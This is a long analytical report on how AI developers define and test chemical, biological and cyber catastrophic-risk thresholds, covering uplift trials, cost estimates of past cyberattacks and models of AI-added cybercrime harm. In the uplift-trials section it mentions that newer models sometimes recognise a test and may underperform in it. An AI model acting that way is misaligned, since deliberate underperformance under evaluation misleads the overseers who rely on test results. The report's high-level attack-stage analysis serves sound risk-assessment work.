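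Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a measure of risk, since expected harm depends on probability as well as severity. But "severe scale" still needs a figure. In May 2025 the company's threshold referred to a "mass casualty event", so assessors at least knew what kind of harm to count.

CB-1 combines the least skilled attackers with a very high level of harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in a footnote that "catastrophic risk" means the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and that the company handles the figures in SB 53 separately. If "catastrophic damages" in CB-1 means something similar, a poisoning that kills 60 people is far below that level.

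Small differences in the verbs affect which stages an assessor has to test. Under the Forum's wording, help with any one of obtaining, producing or deploying is enough. CB-1 requires both getting a weapon and deploying it, so an assessment that leaves out deployment is incomplete. OpenAI's High covers only creating the threat, so an assessor could follow its wording without testing deployment. Amazon's threshold, as the Forum recorded it, is whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so an assessor also has to estimate how often the attempt would work.

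Anterola and colleagues find that the three leading companies mean roughly the same thing at the lower level, but warn that agreement on vague phrases is a weak basis for a common rule. At the upper level, they find no published equivalent from Google DeepMind and no published test in which OpenAI had put its Critical threshold into operation.

Test results at the lower thresholds now have little effect on which safeguards developers apply. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached High but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic applies its CB-1 safeguards by default to new models at the public frontier. This caution is sensible, but it reduces the incentive to measure whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic says it has prioritized developing better CB-2 tests over improving those for CB-1, so the tests most relevant to a 50-casualty threshold may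 improve the least.

### How Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. Anterola and colleagues quote the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic conceded that if the wording of CB-2 was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave "significant help" to people trying to produce novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that didn't match the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text.

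A model that finds the right papers and explains them clearly can save an expert team weeks of work, and most people would call that significant help. Under the old wording, such help could count even if the team would have succeeded without it.

Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May 2026. Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 printed the old and new definitions side by side. The main differences are:

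| | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help required | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Actors | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | For example, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| Work covered | Creating or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | The whole process from design to deployment, including formulation and dissemination |
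| Harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |

Under the new definition, the model must enable the team to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes suggest that "a small number" might be hundreds, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The revised threshold requires less severe harm but much more help from the model. A weapon that could cause another Covid-19 now counts, whereas previously a weapon had to be capable of far worse. If a model cuts an expert team's project from three years to one, but the team still has to recruit the specialist, the model has given significant help under the old wording but has not substituted for the specialist under the new one.

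The omitted case is important. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says that the model may save even experts substantial time, and that it is uncertain how much the model could speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise.

The system card calls the change a clarification of the earlier threshold's intent, but Anthropic's public list of policy updates says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to better track the relevant threat model. "Revises" is more accurate, because some models would meet one version of the threshold but not the other.

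Anthropic also argues that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold would place them below the new one. This is plausible, since substituting for a specialist is much harder than helping. But a model below the new threshold may still have met the old one, and Anthropic itself says that many models did, if the old threshold is read literally.

The change probably didn't decide whether Anthropic could release Opus 4.8. The company judged the model weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already placed below CB-2 because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. The new wording is better in some ways, since it names the bottleneck and the stages. But Anthropic could have kept "significant help to expert teams" as a separate level with its own safeguards. Anthropic's finding that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the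 higher threshold is about whether the model can replace specialists, and it leaves open how much the model helps them.

The April card also described CB-1 as too loosely specified to judge with confidence. The changelog for version 3.3 mentions a revision only to the novel weapons threshold. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, CB-1 still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, the same phrase that caused the trouble in CB-2.

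### Which stages the public tests reach

The table below is based on the classification by Anterola and colleagues, with some newer scores from the Opus 4.8 card. A test is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

| Test | Stages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Ideation | Saturated |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | Ideation to enhancement | Close to saturated |
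| Long virology tasks for AI agents | Mainly acquisition | Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on two tasks |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | Enhancement | Mythos Preview scored 57%, experts 22% |
| Biological sequence design and prediction | Enhancement | Mythos Preview was above the 75th percentile of human participants |
| OpenAI's newer troubleshooting test | Enhancement and formulation | Not saturated, but only OpenAI uses it |
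| Tests specific to delivery | Delivery | No agreed test |

The written questions cover more stages than the table suggests. OpenAI wrote questions about all five of the stages it uses, including release, and GPT-5 saturated every set. But writing a good answer about a late stage is still a form of planning, which is presumably why Anterola and colleagues assign the whole test to ideation.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring tacit knowledge, because the model has to work out why an experiment failed. A score more than twice the experts' average is impressive, but the multiple-choice format limits what can be concluded from it.

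Anthropic's definition of the CB-2 threshold covers the whole process, including formulation and dissemination, but the two automated tests the company ran on Opus 4.8 for this threshold measure only design and prediction. On the design task, the model stayed below the 75th percentile of 57 human participants from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. On the prediction task, it beat the 90th percentile. Anthropic describes these tests as early indicators of a capability that is necessary for the threat but not sufficient. A poor result can therefore help rule a model out, but even an excellent one can't show that the model has crossed the threshold.

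Errors in automated grading can also distort results. In a test of whether suppliers' screening would catch a model's designs, Opus 4.8 evaded screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, a generally stronger model, evaded it for none. Anthropic traced most of the difference to a grading script that had penalised a reasonable approach. Anthropic doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the mistake would have been harder to spot if the results had matched expectations.

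Chemistry has even less coverage. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons testing with experts for Opus 4.8. It relied on automated tests in biology and one in organic chemistry, which showed that the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Experts had found that Mythos Preview saved time by combining published information but made errors that would lead to failure. Comparing the two models is a reasonable shortcut when the new one is weaker overall, but it gives little direct evidence about a chemical attack that injures 60 people, since Anthropic says it focuses mainly on the risks with the largest consequences.

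### What the uplift trials found

Uplift trials come closer than question sets to measuring a change in what an attacker could do. But they are expensive and slow, and Anthropic ran none for Opus 4.8.

For a 2025 trial, Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 contractors spend up to two days drafting an acquisition plan. One group used only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). *Indicator Human uplift trials* lists no such trial for the six other companies it compared. Anthropic's trial covered ideation and acquisition, and only on paper.

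Anthropic's best-known results are the ratios of protocol scores for people with a model to scores for people without one. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

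The samples were small, and the ratios came without confidence intervals. In a hypothetical trial with ten people in each group, average scores of 30 and 57 out of 100, and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, the ratio would be 1.9, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 2.7. A trial of this size couldn't distinguish 1.82 from 1.97, or either of them from 2. Anterola and colleagues add that newer models sometimes recognise a test and may perform worse in it, so the apparent fall with Opus 4.6 may not reflect a loss of ability.

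Doubling a score also doesn't necessarily double the chance of success. A rubric adds up points, so a plan can earn 80% while containing one mistake that would make the whole attack fail. Counting plans without a critical error would better reflect the chance of success. The summary of the Mythos Preview exercise similarly assesses whole plans, stating that the graders judged none both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

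Anterola and colleagues classify Anthropic's expert trials as covering every stage from ideation to delivery. That seems generous, because the trials score protocols, which only describe what somebody would do. At best, a score reflects knowledge about the late stages, not the ability to complete them.

A RAND study published in 2024 had a similar limit. Teams produced attack plans with or without the language models of the time, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. RAND judged each plan as a whole, so the result gives no estimate of the models' effect on any particular stage.

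The randomized trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), described earlier, is different because participants did laboratory work. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with language models (5.2%) and five succeeded without them (6.6%). The trial tested the kind of hands-on skills needed in the acquisition and enhancement stages, but not formulation or delivery.

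The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The result is good evidence against the very large uplift that forecasters had expected, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. Published findings on models newer than those in the trial, including Mythos Preview, come mainly from written plans and automated tests.

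The laboratory trial is the most relevant of these studies to the 50-casualty threshold because its participants were novices. However, it covered only biology, so an assessor would need a separate trial for chemistry.

### Why formulation and delivery lack agreed tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, included both formulation and release in its 2025 list of abilities that developers should test. But according to Anterola and colleagues, the National Academies identified the lack of agreed methods for testing AI at these stages as a problem.

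A full test would require someone to make and use a weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers can substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, but they have to show that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one. They can't check this against past attacks, because there are too few. Few specialists know the late stages well, and much of what they know is restricted.

Publishing a late-stage test is also dangerous, because a useful one contains realistic problems and a marking scheme that separates good answers from bad ones. Someone planning an attack could learn more from the marking scheme than from the model. Even the questions alone would reveal which difficulties specialists consider most important. A public test would also lose its value if developers trained later models on it, deliberately or not.

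Outsiders can't tell whether a secret test is hard, relevant or fairly marked. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies' private tests make it difficult for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. As a compromise, companies could publish a test's purpose, the stage it covers, the score and the reviewers' names, while keeping the questions and answers restricted. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its wider risk reports, in which different outside reviewers may examine different unredacted sections, provided each part of the report has at least one reviewer.

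A common late-stage test would need more than this, because several companies would have to use the same restricted material. A government institute with cleared staff could hold the material and run the test on each company's models. It would then give each company a score and, where necessary, a warning.

### What an assessor can conclude without late-stage tests

A model that fails badly at planning and troubleshooting is unlikely to help much with a complete attack. Developers could therefore use early-stage tests to clear weak models, and for several years they did. Leading models now do well on most of these tests, so developers can no longer clear them this way.

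Good early-stage results don't prove that a model has crossed a threshold either. The assessor should mark the late stages as unknown, not safe. Suppose tests suggest that a model triples a novice's chance of getting through the early stages, and specialists think its effect on each of two late stages could be anything from none to a doubling. The model would then multiply the novice's overall chance of success by between 3 and 12. If the developer can tolerate at most a fivefold increase, it can't justify a release without safeguards on this evidence, although nobody has shown that the model is too dangerous.

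Comparisons between models need less evidence. If a developer has examined a stronger model and protected it adequately, a weaker one with the same protections should pose no greater risk. Anthropic reasoned this way about Opus 4.8. This reasoning depends on the models ranking in the same order on the untested stages, but Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, at predicting the properties of biological sequences. An assessor who relies on a comparison should list such exceptions and explain why they don't matter, as Anthropic did.

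Models still fall short of the best human specialists at several demanding tasks, which an assessor can cite as reassurance about pandemic-scale harm. Weakness in original research is much less reassuring at the 50-casualty threshold, because an attacker may not need that level of expertise to reach it.

### Why there is no defensible biological threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum threshold for biological weapons that every company could adopt, but concluded in July 2026 that nobody can yet set one defensibly. The threshold would need a test that is unsaturated, accepted by several organisations and relevant to the whole pathway, and no existing test meets all three conditions. The written questions are saturated. The virology troubleshooting test is unsaturated and widely accepted, but it covers only one stage. Anthropic's expert trials cover more of the pathway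 than either, but other researchers can't repeat them.

They describe a possible threshold. Experts would estimate a model's uplift at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. The model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the results, it more than doubled, for example, the chance of a successful attack. Read literally, this rule is cautious, because it would require safeguards even if only a tenth of the simulations passed the limit.

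A second condition makes the rule less cautious by requiring the uplift to be concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery. Anterola and colleagues include it because they regard gains at ideation and enhancement as already saturated and unlikely to change the result, but they say elsewhere that tests of enhancement are not saturated. Help with the early stages also raises the overall chance of success, unless an attacker already finds those stages easy. It would be better to count uplift at every stage and calculate how much each one matters.

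AI models would also cross the proposed threshold later than California's SB 53 implies, because the threshold rests on mass-casualty scenarios and the law covers attacks orders of magnitude smaller. Anterola and colleagues call the threshold a "conservative complement" to the law. "Conservative" here means slow to require action, which is the less cautious choice for a safety rule.

Suppose a new model raises a small group's chance of harming more than 50 people from 1% to 3% per attempt, but leaves its chance of harming more than a thousand at 0.1%. This could happen if the model helps with a late stage of the attack only at the smaller scale, whereas help with planning alone would raise both chances in proportion. If such groups make ten attempts a year, the expected number of attacks above California's line rises from one every ten years to three every ten years. A rule triggered by a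 doubling of the chance at the thousand-casualty level would not be triggered.

A developer that wants to cover both thresholds therefore needs an estimate for each, and the lower one must include novices and chemical weapons. The lower estimate may be easier to produce, because trials with novices cost less than trials with world-class specialists, and the harmless substitute tasks can be simpler. CB-2 as currently defined would be especially hard to test directly. The obvious trial would compare a team that has the model with a team that has one of the few hundred leading specialists, and Anthropic would have to recruit enough of those specialists.

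## Cyber pathways: from one intrusion to disrupted infrastructure

A cyberattack usually starts with a break-in at one organisation, whether the attacker wants to steal customer records or cut off a region's electricity. Most break-ins harm that organisation and few others. Judging from past events, five conditions can make the harm much larger: many targets at once, a shared supplier or software, spread beyond the intended victim, effects on physical equipment, and slow recovery.

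### Conditions that increase the harm

A cyber attack can hit many targets without causing large economic losses. In 2023, a criminal attack on the file transfer service MOVEit affected more than 2,000 organisations and exposed the personal data of about 64 million people. The economic loss in the UK was close to negligible, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. This was presumably because most victims could keep working.

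Shared software makes organisations more likely to fail together. Suppose an attacker tries to shut down 20 power companies in the same week and has a 10% chance at each (the figures are invented). If the companies use unrelated systems and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of shutting down at least ten is about 1 in 140,000. If all 20 depend on the same software, and exploiting one flaw shuts down either all of them or none, the chance is 10%. In both cases the attacker shuts down two companies on average, so an assessor who looks only at the average will miss this difference.

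Cloud computing creates a similar dependence. CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns* reports an estimate that a 24-hour outage of one Amazon data-centre region in Dublin would cost UK organisations about £1 billion in direct revenue, excluding wider effects on supply chains.

Malware can also spread further than its authors intended. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, struck mainly Ukrainian organisations in 2017 but also crippled multinational companies in shipping and pharmaceuticals. A threat model that counts only losses at the intended target would leave out much of this damage.

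Physical effects require more than access to an office network. A power company's switches and a water company's pumps run on separate control systems, so an intruder who can read the company's email may be unable to operate them. If the intruder does damage equipment, engineers can't restore it from a backup, and a replacement may take months to arrive.

Recovery time can matter as much as the initial damage. In late August 2025, an attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) led the carmaker to halt production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades cyber events, put the loss to JLR's UK manufacturing at £108 million for each week without production, or about £540 million in total. It assumed production would then recover steadily over about 13 weeks. Losses over that period would average half the weekly figure and total roughly £700 million, more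 than the loss from the halt itself, unless JLR made up some of the lost production. At the same weekly rate, a two-day stoppage would have cost JLR about £31 million.

A software fault at the UK's air traffic control service cost British organisations a similar amount in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* reports that engineers restored the system within three and a half hours, but British and overseas airlines cancelled about 1,800 flights and the disruption lasted for days. A short failure in critical infrastructure can therefore cost far less than a long one at a single manufacturer.

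### What past events cost

Five attacks and one accident show these conditions in different combinations. The damage estimates cover different losses and come from organisations with different purposes. For example, Kovrr, which models cyber risk for insurers, published *The UK cost of the CrowdStrike incident*, while the figure for Change Healthcare comes from its owner's financial reports.

The table converts pounds at 75 pence to the dollar. It uses $100 billion as the bottom of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's policy.

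| Event | Estimate and who made it | What it covers | Compared with $1 billion | Compared with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts, 2015 | No widely accepted total | – | Almost certainly below | Far below |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion (Verisk PCS, cited by Kovrr) | Economic impact worldwide | 10 times | 10% |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million (the company) | The ransom only | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |
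| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion (its owner, UnitedHealth Group) | The owner's response costs and lost business in 2024 | 3 times | 3% |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024, an accident | £1.7–2.3 billion, or $2.3–3.1 billion (Kovrr) | UK business interruption, response and later costs such as litigation | 2–3 times | 2–3% |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion, or $2.5 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | UK lost profit, fixed costs and recovery, including suppliers | 2.5 times | 2.5% |

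In Ukraine, attackers broke into three regional electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They reached physical equipment, but staff restored power by operating the equipment manually. Even at a deliberately high $100 per customer per hour, a six-hour outage for all 225,000 customers would cost only $135 million.

Colonial Pipeline supplied nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals attacked its business computers with ransomware, and the company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. The attackers disrupted infrastructure without taking control of the pipeline's physical systems. The ransom is a very poor measure of the total harm because it excludes the fuel shortages and higher prices that followed.

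Change Healthcare handled payments and prescriptions for a large part of the American health system. When it went offline, hospitals and pharmacies that nobody had attacked could no longer process claims normally. UnitedHealth's $3.1 billion figure doesn't include the losses of those hospitals and pharmacies, so the total was probably higher.

The CrowdStrike outage began with a faulty update to security software, and its estimated UK cost was similar to that of the JLR attack. Kovrr modelled the cost from how widely British firms used such software and CrowdStrike's share of the market, rather than adding up losses that firms reported (Wells, 2024, *CrowdStrike IT outage could cost UK economy up to £2.3bn*). The accident shows how far a failure in shared software can reach, but it doesn't show that an attacker could cause the same failure. CrowdStrike also identified the fault quickly and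 helped customers fix it, whereas an attacker might try to prolong the damage.

Four of the six events passed $1 billion in economic loss. Far fewer would clearly pass California's threshold, which counts only property damage or loss. JLR's halted production, for example, probably wouldn't qualify. None of the six comes near $100 billion. NotPetya would have to have been ten times as costly to reach that, or about eight times after adjusting for inflation. Assessors can therefore use past attacks as examples for the $1 billion threshold, but have to extrapolate for the $100 billion one.

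### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale

The Cyber Monitoring Centre grades cyber events in the UK from Category 1 to Category 5, on a scale modelled on the hurricane scale. The insurance industry set up the Centre as an independent body, partly so that insurers and their customers could agree in advance which events a policy covers. A technical committee makes the final decision on each event's category.

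An event's category depends on the total financial loss and the number of organisations affected. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) explains that an organisation counts as affected if the event costs its UK operations at least £1,000. The loss includes business interruption, response costs and extortion payments, but not regulatory fines or payments made as an apology. An event with losses below £100 million is in Category 1. To be in Category 5, an event must cause losses above £5 billion and affect more than 136,000 organisations.

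The JLR incident was in Category 3, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre defined for that event as a loss of £1–5 billion and a material effect on more than 2,700 organisations. It affected more than 5,000, nearly all of them suppliers, dealers and other businesses that depended on JLR. The CrowdStrike outage was also in Category 3, but it began with the same software failing at thousands of firms at once, while the JLR incident began with a single victim.

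Recording both loss and breadth lets an assessor distinguish between attacks with similar total losses. Attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op cost £270–440 million and were in Category 2, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*. An attack that took £300,000 from each of a thousand small firms would cost about the same, but it would follow a different pathway and require different safeguards.

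The scale is an incomplete guide to severity, though, because it doesn't count deaths or the value of lost treatment. In 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests blood for London hospitals, delaying medical procedures and contributing to blood shortages. That attack was in Category 2, the same as the attacks on the retailers. The centre's figures also cover different losses from Kovrr's, because the centre aims to publish within 30 days and leaves out delayed losses such as litigation.

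The bands fit the $1 billion threshold much better than OpenAI's $100 billion threshold. A loss of $1 billion is about £750 million, near the top of the Category 2 range, while $100 billion is about £75 billion, or 15 times the Category 5 minimum. Like the top level of the UK's risk register, Category 5 has no upper limit, so an assessor would need extra levels for the largest attacks. She would also have to add losses outside the UK, including those at JLR's foreign factories.

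### Where the pathway should end

The endpoint of a cyberattack threat model depends on the severity threshold. If one costly intrusion is enough to meet the threshold, the pathway ends when the attacker controls the victim's network. The assessor then estimates the loss from the victim's size, its customers and suppliers, and how long its operations are likely to stop. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows that an intrusion at one large company can cause a loss above $1 billion.

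If the threshold requires disrupted infrastructure, the pathway needs three more stages. The attacker must affect enough targets, reach the systems that deliver the service, and keep the service down longer than operators can manage with backups or manual work. For electricity and water, the second stage usually requires reaching physical control systems.

Some invented figures show what an assessor can miss by stopping early. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of controlling one company's network. Its chances at the three further stages are 10%, 20% and 25%, each assuming success at the stages before. The chance of disrupting infrastructure is

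0.20 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If an AI system raises the chance of affecting enough targets from 10% to 50%, the overall chance rises to one in 200. A threat model that ends at control of a network would show no change at all.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the probabilities of success at each required phase of a cyberattack, and they allow for alternative ways of getting in. But they don't adjust those probabilities for the attacker's skill, and they ignore correlation between phases. These simplifications are riskier for infrastructure than for ordinary crime, because the few groups able to reach physical control systems are probably also better at every earlier phase. Their main evidence about AI capability comes from a simulated attack on one corporate network, so it applies most directly to the shorter pathway.

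The three additional stages don't always require separate work. An attacker who shuts down a company like Change Healthcare affects thousands of organisations through a single break-in. Physical equipment doesn't have to fail either. In the Colonial Pipeline attack, the company's managers stopped the fuel themselves. An assessor should therefore write at least two pathways to disrupted infrastructure, one in which the attacker breaks into many operators and one in which the attacker breaks into a single company that many operators depend on. A model that can't manage a campaign against 20 utilities might still help someone attack one supplier that all 20 need.

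### How readily intrusions become disruption

The main objection to infrastructure scenarios is that attackers have broken into critical systems many times without causing much lasting disruption. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, according to Arab48's *أكثر من 200 هجوم سيبراني استهدف البنية التحتية البريطانية خلال عام* (2026). About three-quarters had suspected links to states. Yet the most expensive cyber event in the UK that year appears to have been the attack on the carmaker JLR, rather than one on critical infrastructure.

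Other cases fit the objection. In 2012, Iranian malware wiped more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but oil production continued. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many specialists expected a wave of attacks on Western companies. Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC and sits on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, told Computer Weekly that this "transparently did not happen". *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, written by Mican for the risk-modelling company Moody's, says that attacks which spread to thousands of organisations are rare.

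The record offers limited reassurance, because many of these intruders may not have been trying to disrupt anything. The NCSC's 200 incidents include attempts to gain access as well as attempts to do damage, and a spy has good reason to leave the system running. An intrusion held in reserve for a war shouldn't count as a failed attempt at disruption either. Martin himself thinks Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group inside infrastructure networks in the US and Asia, could cause a Category 5 event if it acted, though nobody can check that judgement against a past attack, and it is unknown whether the group is present in the UK.

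Attackers' motives can also be unclear after the event. Computer Weekly links the JLR attack to a hacking collective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 300 UK Firms Hit by Ransomware in a Year* reports a later claim that the attackers were Russian hackers who may have wanted sabotage more than money. Motive affects the threat model because criminals who want a ransom usually have to offer the victim a way to recover, while saboteurs don't.

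People who worry about AI-assisted attacks reply that the record mostly reflects a shortage of skilled attackers. A team that needs several people to study each network can work on only a few networks at a time. If software does most of that work, the same team could attack many more at once, and the harm may grow faster than the number of targets.

Suppose a country has four repair teams, each able to restore one power company in three days. An attack on four companies causes 12 company-days without service. An attack on 20 keeps some of them waiting for a team:

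4 × (3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15) = 180 company-days

Attacking five times as many targets produces 15 times as much disruption. In past attacks on one or a few operators, neighbouring companies could lend staff and equipment, so those attacks would then be a poor guide to wider ones.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives this reply some support. In seven of its nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm through a mix of more attackers, more attempts, better chances of success and greater damage. The chances of success rose most for breaking in, running malicious software and carrying out the final, damaging stage. But human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario. The other estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and the report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

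Recent attacks don't yet show the change the reply predicts. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, reports the NCSC's finding that states' recent attacks mostly didn't depend on advanced AI systems working alone from start to finish. The attackers mainly used weaknesses defenders already knew about. Four familiar ways in accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations. Attacks could be easier to automate because the same weaknesses recur at many targets, but defenders could also prevent many attacks with protections they already have.

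The NCSC still expects the threat to grow. Its November 2026 statement, *Cyber chief*, warns of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years. This forecast is about attacks, which can fail or last only an hour.

The argument about automation is stronger for getting into many networks than for disrupting physical equipment, which differs from site to site and often has manual controls. Getting into many networks also does not necessarily cause large losses. The MOVEit attack had thousands of simultaneous victims but caused almost no economic loss in the UK. Automation could also help defenders find intruders and rebuild systems, which would shorten the repair times in the example.

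An assessor should therefore give more weight to attacks on shared suppliers, since one intrusion at Change Healthcare disrupted a whole sector. She should still include simultaneous attacks on many utilities, but give that scenario a wide probability range. For that scenario, she also needs to specify how many operators must fail at once and how long they could manage without their normal systems. If 20 operators have to fail for a week, evidence that an AI system can break into one of them covers only the start of the pathway.

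## Cyber assessments: many small losses or one disaster

Anterola and colleagues assume that, without any help from AI, criminals defraud companies by email about 340,000 times a year and take $250,000 each time, for a total of $85 billion. No single fraud comes close to the $1 billion threshold in California's law, so the law would count none of them. An assessor who counts aggregate harm, meaning the sum over a year, would treat even a small AI-driven rise in these frauds as a serious danger, while one who counts single-incident harm would leave them out and look at power grids and shared suppliers.

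There are decent reasons for either choice. The victims of many small frauds can lose as much in total as the victims of one disaster, and an AI developer may supply the same system to all the fraudsters. But a concentrated loss is harder to absorb. If 100,000 firms each lose $100,000, most of them will probably stay in business. A single attack that costs the same $10 billion in a week could leave a region without fuel or working hospitals.

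The same dollar threshold is also far easier to reach by adding up losses over a year than through a single incident. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a rise of 0.2% adds $1 billion, 2% adds $10 billion and 20% adds $100 billion. Nobody could detect a rise of 0.2%, because the 90% interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

That baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviews 27 earlier estimates and then builds its own by extrapolating a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world. GovAI, the research centre that published the work, breaks the total down in its summary, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, into roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The defence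 spending isn't damage from any particular attack, so it doesn't belong in a single-incident count.

### How AI adds $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues divide attackers into five levels of skill and give each level two types of attack. They then estimate how much harm an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. For phishing, where criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they start from 80 million attempts a year. They assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000:

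80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The table groups their ten types of attack by level. The last column follows from their inputs.

| Attacker level and types of attack | Loss per success | Harm added per year | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: phishing, simple malware | $10,000–20,000 | $26.4 billion | 2.3 million |
| 2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $250,000–550,000 | $23.25 billion | 75,000 |
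| 3: ransomware and data theft at large organisations | $4 million | $18 billion | 4,500 |
| 4: attacks on well-defended organisations and shared suppliers | $50–500 million | $0.24 billion | 1.6 |
| 5: infrastructure disruption, national-scale attacks | $3–10 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.003 |

The two lowest levels add $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total, and the other three add $18.25 billion.

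The same inputs give a very different result for single-incident harm. Only level 5 attacks cost more than $1 billion each, and AI adds one of those about every 380 years. The calculation can therefore support both the claim that public access to such a model is very dangerous and the claim that it hardly changes the risk of a disaster.

The second claim is much weaker than it looks. The calculation gives each type of attack one fixed loss, so every attack on a shared supplier costs $500 million. Real losses vary, and the attack on Change Healthcare cost its owner about $3.1 billion. The calculation also assumes that only 0.1% to 0.2% of the extra attempts at level 5 succeed, because these operations need rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent. If the newcomers succeeded 10% of the time, as existing attackers do, AI would add a billion-dollar event about every seven years. That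 would raise the yearly total by less than 1%, so an assessor who watched only the total would hardly notice.

### Which inputs are guesses

Outside evidence supports two inputs, the $500 billion baseline and the results of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rest themselves. They fitted the ten types of attack to the $500 billion total, so the large share from low-skill attackers is an assumption rather than a finding. Their baseline also implies about seven attacks a year that cost $3 billion or more each, far more than the public record suggests.

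The headline figure is also only loosely tied to the simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, so the calculation assumes that extra attacks by level 3 criminals have a 60% chance of success. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimates for each phase of such an attack, they get 8.4%. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion. Even an AI model that never completed the simulation would add $49.9 billion by their method, so nearly three-quarters of the headline figure does not depend on the test result.

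Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The calculation ignores AI's help to defenders, who may be best equipped against phishing and simple malware. If AI-assisted defence cancelled half the added harm from the two lowest levels, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If criminals who are already active used AI and reached the same rates, they would add another $96.5 billion in harm. Fully automated attacks could also increase the number of attempts by much more than 20%.

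The $67.9 billion estimate is best read as a sign that a widely available model could plausibly add more than $1 billion a year to cybercrime losses. That conclusion holds under most changes to the inputs, mainly because $1 billion is so small compared with total losses.

### Access multipliers and the 1.5% target

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model and on the level of the attacker. A factor of 1 represents public access.

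| Release | Multiplier, level 1 | Multiplier, level 5 | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
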